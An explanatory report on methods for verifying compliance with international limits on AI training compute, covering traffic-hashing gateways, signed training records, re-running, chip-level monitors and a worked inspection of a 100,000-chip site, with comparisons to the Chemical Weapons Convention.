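A hidden training run is of little use unless the results can leave the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a gateway on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. Each gateway computes a "hash" of the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. Inspectors receive only the hashes. Later they can pick some at random and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility for checking.

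The operator also gets protection, and neither side has to trust the other's processors. An optical splitter lets the operator watch the line to the inspectors and confirm that only hashes go out. The gateway rewrites the timing and labels of the data packets, which could otherwise carry hidden messages in either direction.

Inspectors can keep the checking manageable by sampling records at random. If the operator has misreported one record in a thousand, checking 3,200 gives inspectors a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are.

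The gateway is still only a design, but Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. It would detect attempts to send out the results of a forbidden run, but not the run itself. It would work only if guards or cameras made sure that nobody carried a drive out of the building or laid another cable. The operator would also have to store everything it might later need to produce, including customers' conversations, which would create a new target for thieves.

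### Records and re-running

A developer can also use hashes to record the training itself, by saving the model's weights at intervals and hashing them together with the training data and code. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a working version that signs such records automatically, but it handles only simple models for tables and images. A signature proves that nobody has changed the record since it was signed, but not that the record was true or complete.

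Someone has to repeat part of the work to test the record. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes how a customer could re-run selected blocks of training in a protected part of a processor and compare the results with the recorded hashes and numbers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* proposes that, under an international agreement, a separate data centre verified by both sides would run the checks without disclosing the data. According to the paper, such a scheme is possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort.

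An honest re-run may not match the original exactly, because chips round numbers in slightly different ways. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains how these tiny differences can build up over a training run until the final weights differ. If inspectors tolerate small differences, a cheat could hide something within them. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reduces this problem for inference, though matching a long training run is harder. It predicted the exact outputs of language models on four types of Nvidia chip, provided the checker knew certain details of the set-up.

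*DiFR* (2025) argues that checkers do not have to repeat everything, because a systematic fault will show up in random samples. It also gives an example of an honest mistake, a bug in Anthropic's service that degraded its models' answers for weeks before the company noticed. A mismatch would therefore be grounds for an inquiry rather than proof of cheating.

Re-running exposes the most sensitive material, because the weights, code and data have to enter the secure facility. Inspectors only need to see whether the results match, but the operator has to trust that the facility is secure. A facility that served several companies would hold many of the industry's most valuable secrets.

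### Devices built into chips

The most ambitious proposals would have the chips report their own activity. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations and data transfers, a secure start-up process and a protected mode for confidential work. But Nvidia designed these features for cloud companies whose customers share machines, and they do not protect the chip from an owner who can physically open it. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), warns that existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced government.

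*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting a second processor next to each AI chip, inside a sealed case. It would monitor the chip's instructions and data, count its operations and erase its own secrets if anyone broke in. It could confirm that a training run had stayed under a limit without revealing the model. Nobody has built one that meets this standard. Ansari cites an estimate that such devices would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of them to come into use. A programme that began now would therefore finish between about 2032 and 2034.

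Trust may be a bigger obstacle than engineering. A government that wanted to cheat could open a few chips in a laboratory, but hardly thousands. The greater danger is that the country making the chips builds a hidden weakness into all of them. China has already questioned Nvidia about a suspected backdoor. The online essay *If you can't trust then verify* points out that decades of arms control talks never produced a chip design that both Washington and Moscow trusted, and suggests that rivals will accept physical inspection more readily.

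### An inspection of a 100,000-chip site

Suppose an agreement bans training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. The operator of a site with 100,000 chips declares that for the past 90 days it has only run finished models for customers. Inspectors must determine whether the site kept to the limit. Assume each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40 percent of that in training (both figures are illustrative).

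A forbidden run would take about 2.9 million chip-days, and the site had 9 million. The operator could have used every chip for 29 days, or about 32,000 chips for the whole period. So large a run is hard to hide, and the inspectors have several chances to find it:

1. **Chips:** they recorded the chips' identifiers and sealed the servers before the period began. They now check 300 chips at random. If the operator has swapped or opened 1 percent of them, the inspectors have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.
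2. **Power:** they look for the rhythm of training in the meter readings. A run on every chip would have to escape notice for 29 days. A run on a third of the chips would be fainter than those that Kimpson and colleagues simulated, in which the main job took about 90 percent of the computing power.
3. **Records:** the operator's hashed records show what each chip did in each hour. If a third of the entries are false, 12 random picks have a 99 percent chance of including at least one.
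4. **Re-running:** a secure facility repeats the work behind those 12 entries and tells the inspectors only whether each result matches.

Re-running declared jobs would expose invented ones, but not real ones whose length was overstated. An operator could declare a half-hour job as a full hour and use the other half hour for training. To rule this out, inspectors would have to show that the declared work accounts for the energy the site used.

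At full speed, the chips could have performed 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, so the limit is about 13 percent of the site's capacity. The table applies the worst-case figures that Kimpson and colleagues calculated for one chip to the whole site, although nobody has shown that they hold at that scale. Each row adds a condition to those above it.

| What the inspectors know or assume | Hidden work they cannot exclude, as a share of capacity | Operations | Could they confirm compliance? |
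|---|---|---|---|
| Energy used and declared number format | 116% | 9.0 × 10²⁶ | No |
| Energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it | 34% | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | No |
| Hidden work resembles the AI computations in the tests | 7.1% | 5.5 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Chips were never fully idle | 5.9% | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

Inspectors could confirm compliance only by assuming that any hidden work resembled two computations that Kimpson and colleagues measured. They cannot check this assumption because they do not know what a cheater would run. Even the 34 percent figure depends on knowing the chips' clock speed, and no method of establishing the clock speed is ready for use.

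With the methods available in late 2026, inspectors who found nothing wrong could honestly say only that they had seen no sign of a forbidden run, not that none had taken place. An agreement that required a yes-or-no answer would have to settle in advance how to treat doubt. Honest operators would often fail if doubt counted as a violation, and a careful cheat would pass if it counted as compliance.

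Interviews and whistleblowers might resolve some doubtful cases. Baker and colleagues consider these methods relatively simple and say they need no new technology, though their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Quite a few engineers would probably have to stay silent to keep a job on 32,000 chips secret.

The inspectors would leave with a chip count, a record of power use and a record of whether each of 12 results matched. A competitor would gain very little from these. The main risk of a leak would be at the secure facility, which might have handled the operator's model weights and its customers' data.

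### What AI papers take from the chemical treaty

Several proposals for AI agreements draw on the Chemical Weapons Convention. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggested short-notice visits to data centres, modelled on the OPCW's challenge inspections. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues want governments to be able to stop the largest training runs, and name the convention as one of the models for their proposal. According to Ansari, they see a strong analogy between controlling the ingredients of chemical weapons and controlling computing power.

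AI chips are like thiodiglycol in that both have many lawful uses. But if somebody turns a tonne of thiodiglycol into mustard gas, that tonne is missing from the plant's stocks, whereas a chip that has trained a forbidden model is still in its rack. Inspectors therefore have to account for how the chip's time was used, which is much harder than accounting for a material.

The draft treaty on superintelligence cites the 1998 American law that implemented the convention as a precedent for making private companies follow an international agreement. This is a good precedent because the law applied to ordinary commercial plants. The draft also cites the 97 chemical weapons production facilities that countries declared, most of which they have verifiably destroyed. These are a weaker precedent because they had made weapons, and their owners had no lawful business there to protect. A data centre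 that will keep serving customers is much more like a commercial plant that makes ink solvent.

Ansari finds significant limits in every comparison with an existing treaty. The most serious for trade secrets is that anyone with access to a model's weights can copy and distribute them without the physical constraints that apply to nuclear material. Ansari makes this point about nuclear treaties, but it applies equally to chemical ones. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a research centre at Uppsala University, compares the OPCW with nuclear inspectors and with the American and Soviet teams who monitored each other's missile factories, and concludes that an AI treaty will probably need to combine features of all three.

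In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) treats the drug companies' lobbying against the biological weapons protocol as a warning. He recommends inspecting only the largest groups of chips and designing the visits so that they do not undermine trade secrets. He also proposes trial inspections of data centres. These would be most useful if they included an espionage test like the one at Luling.
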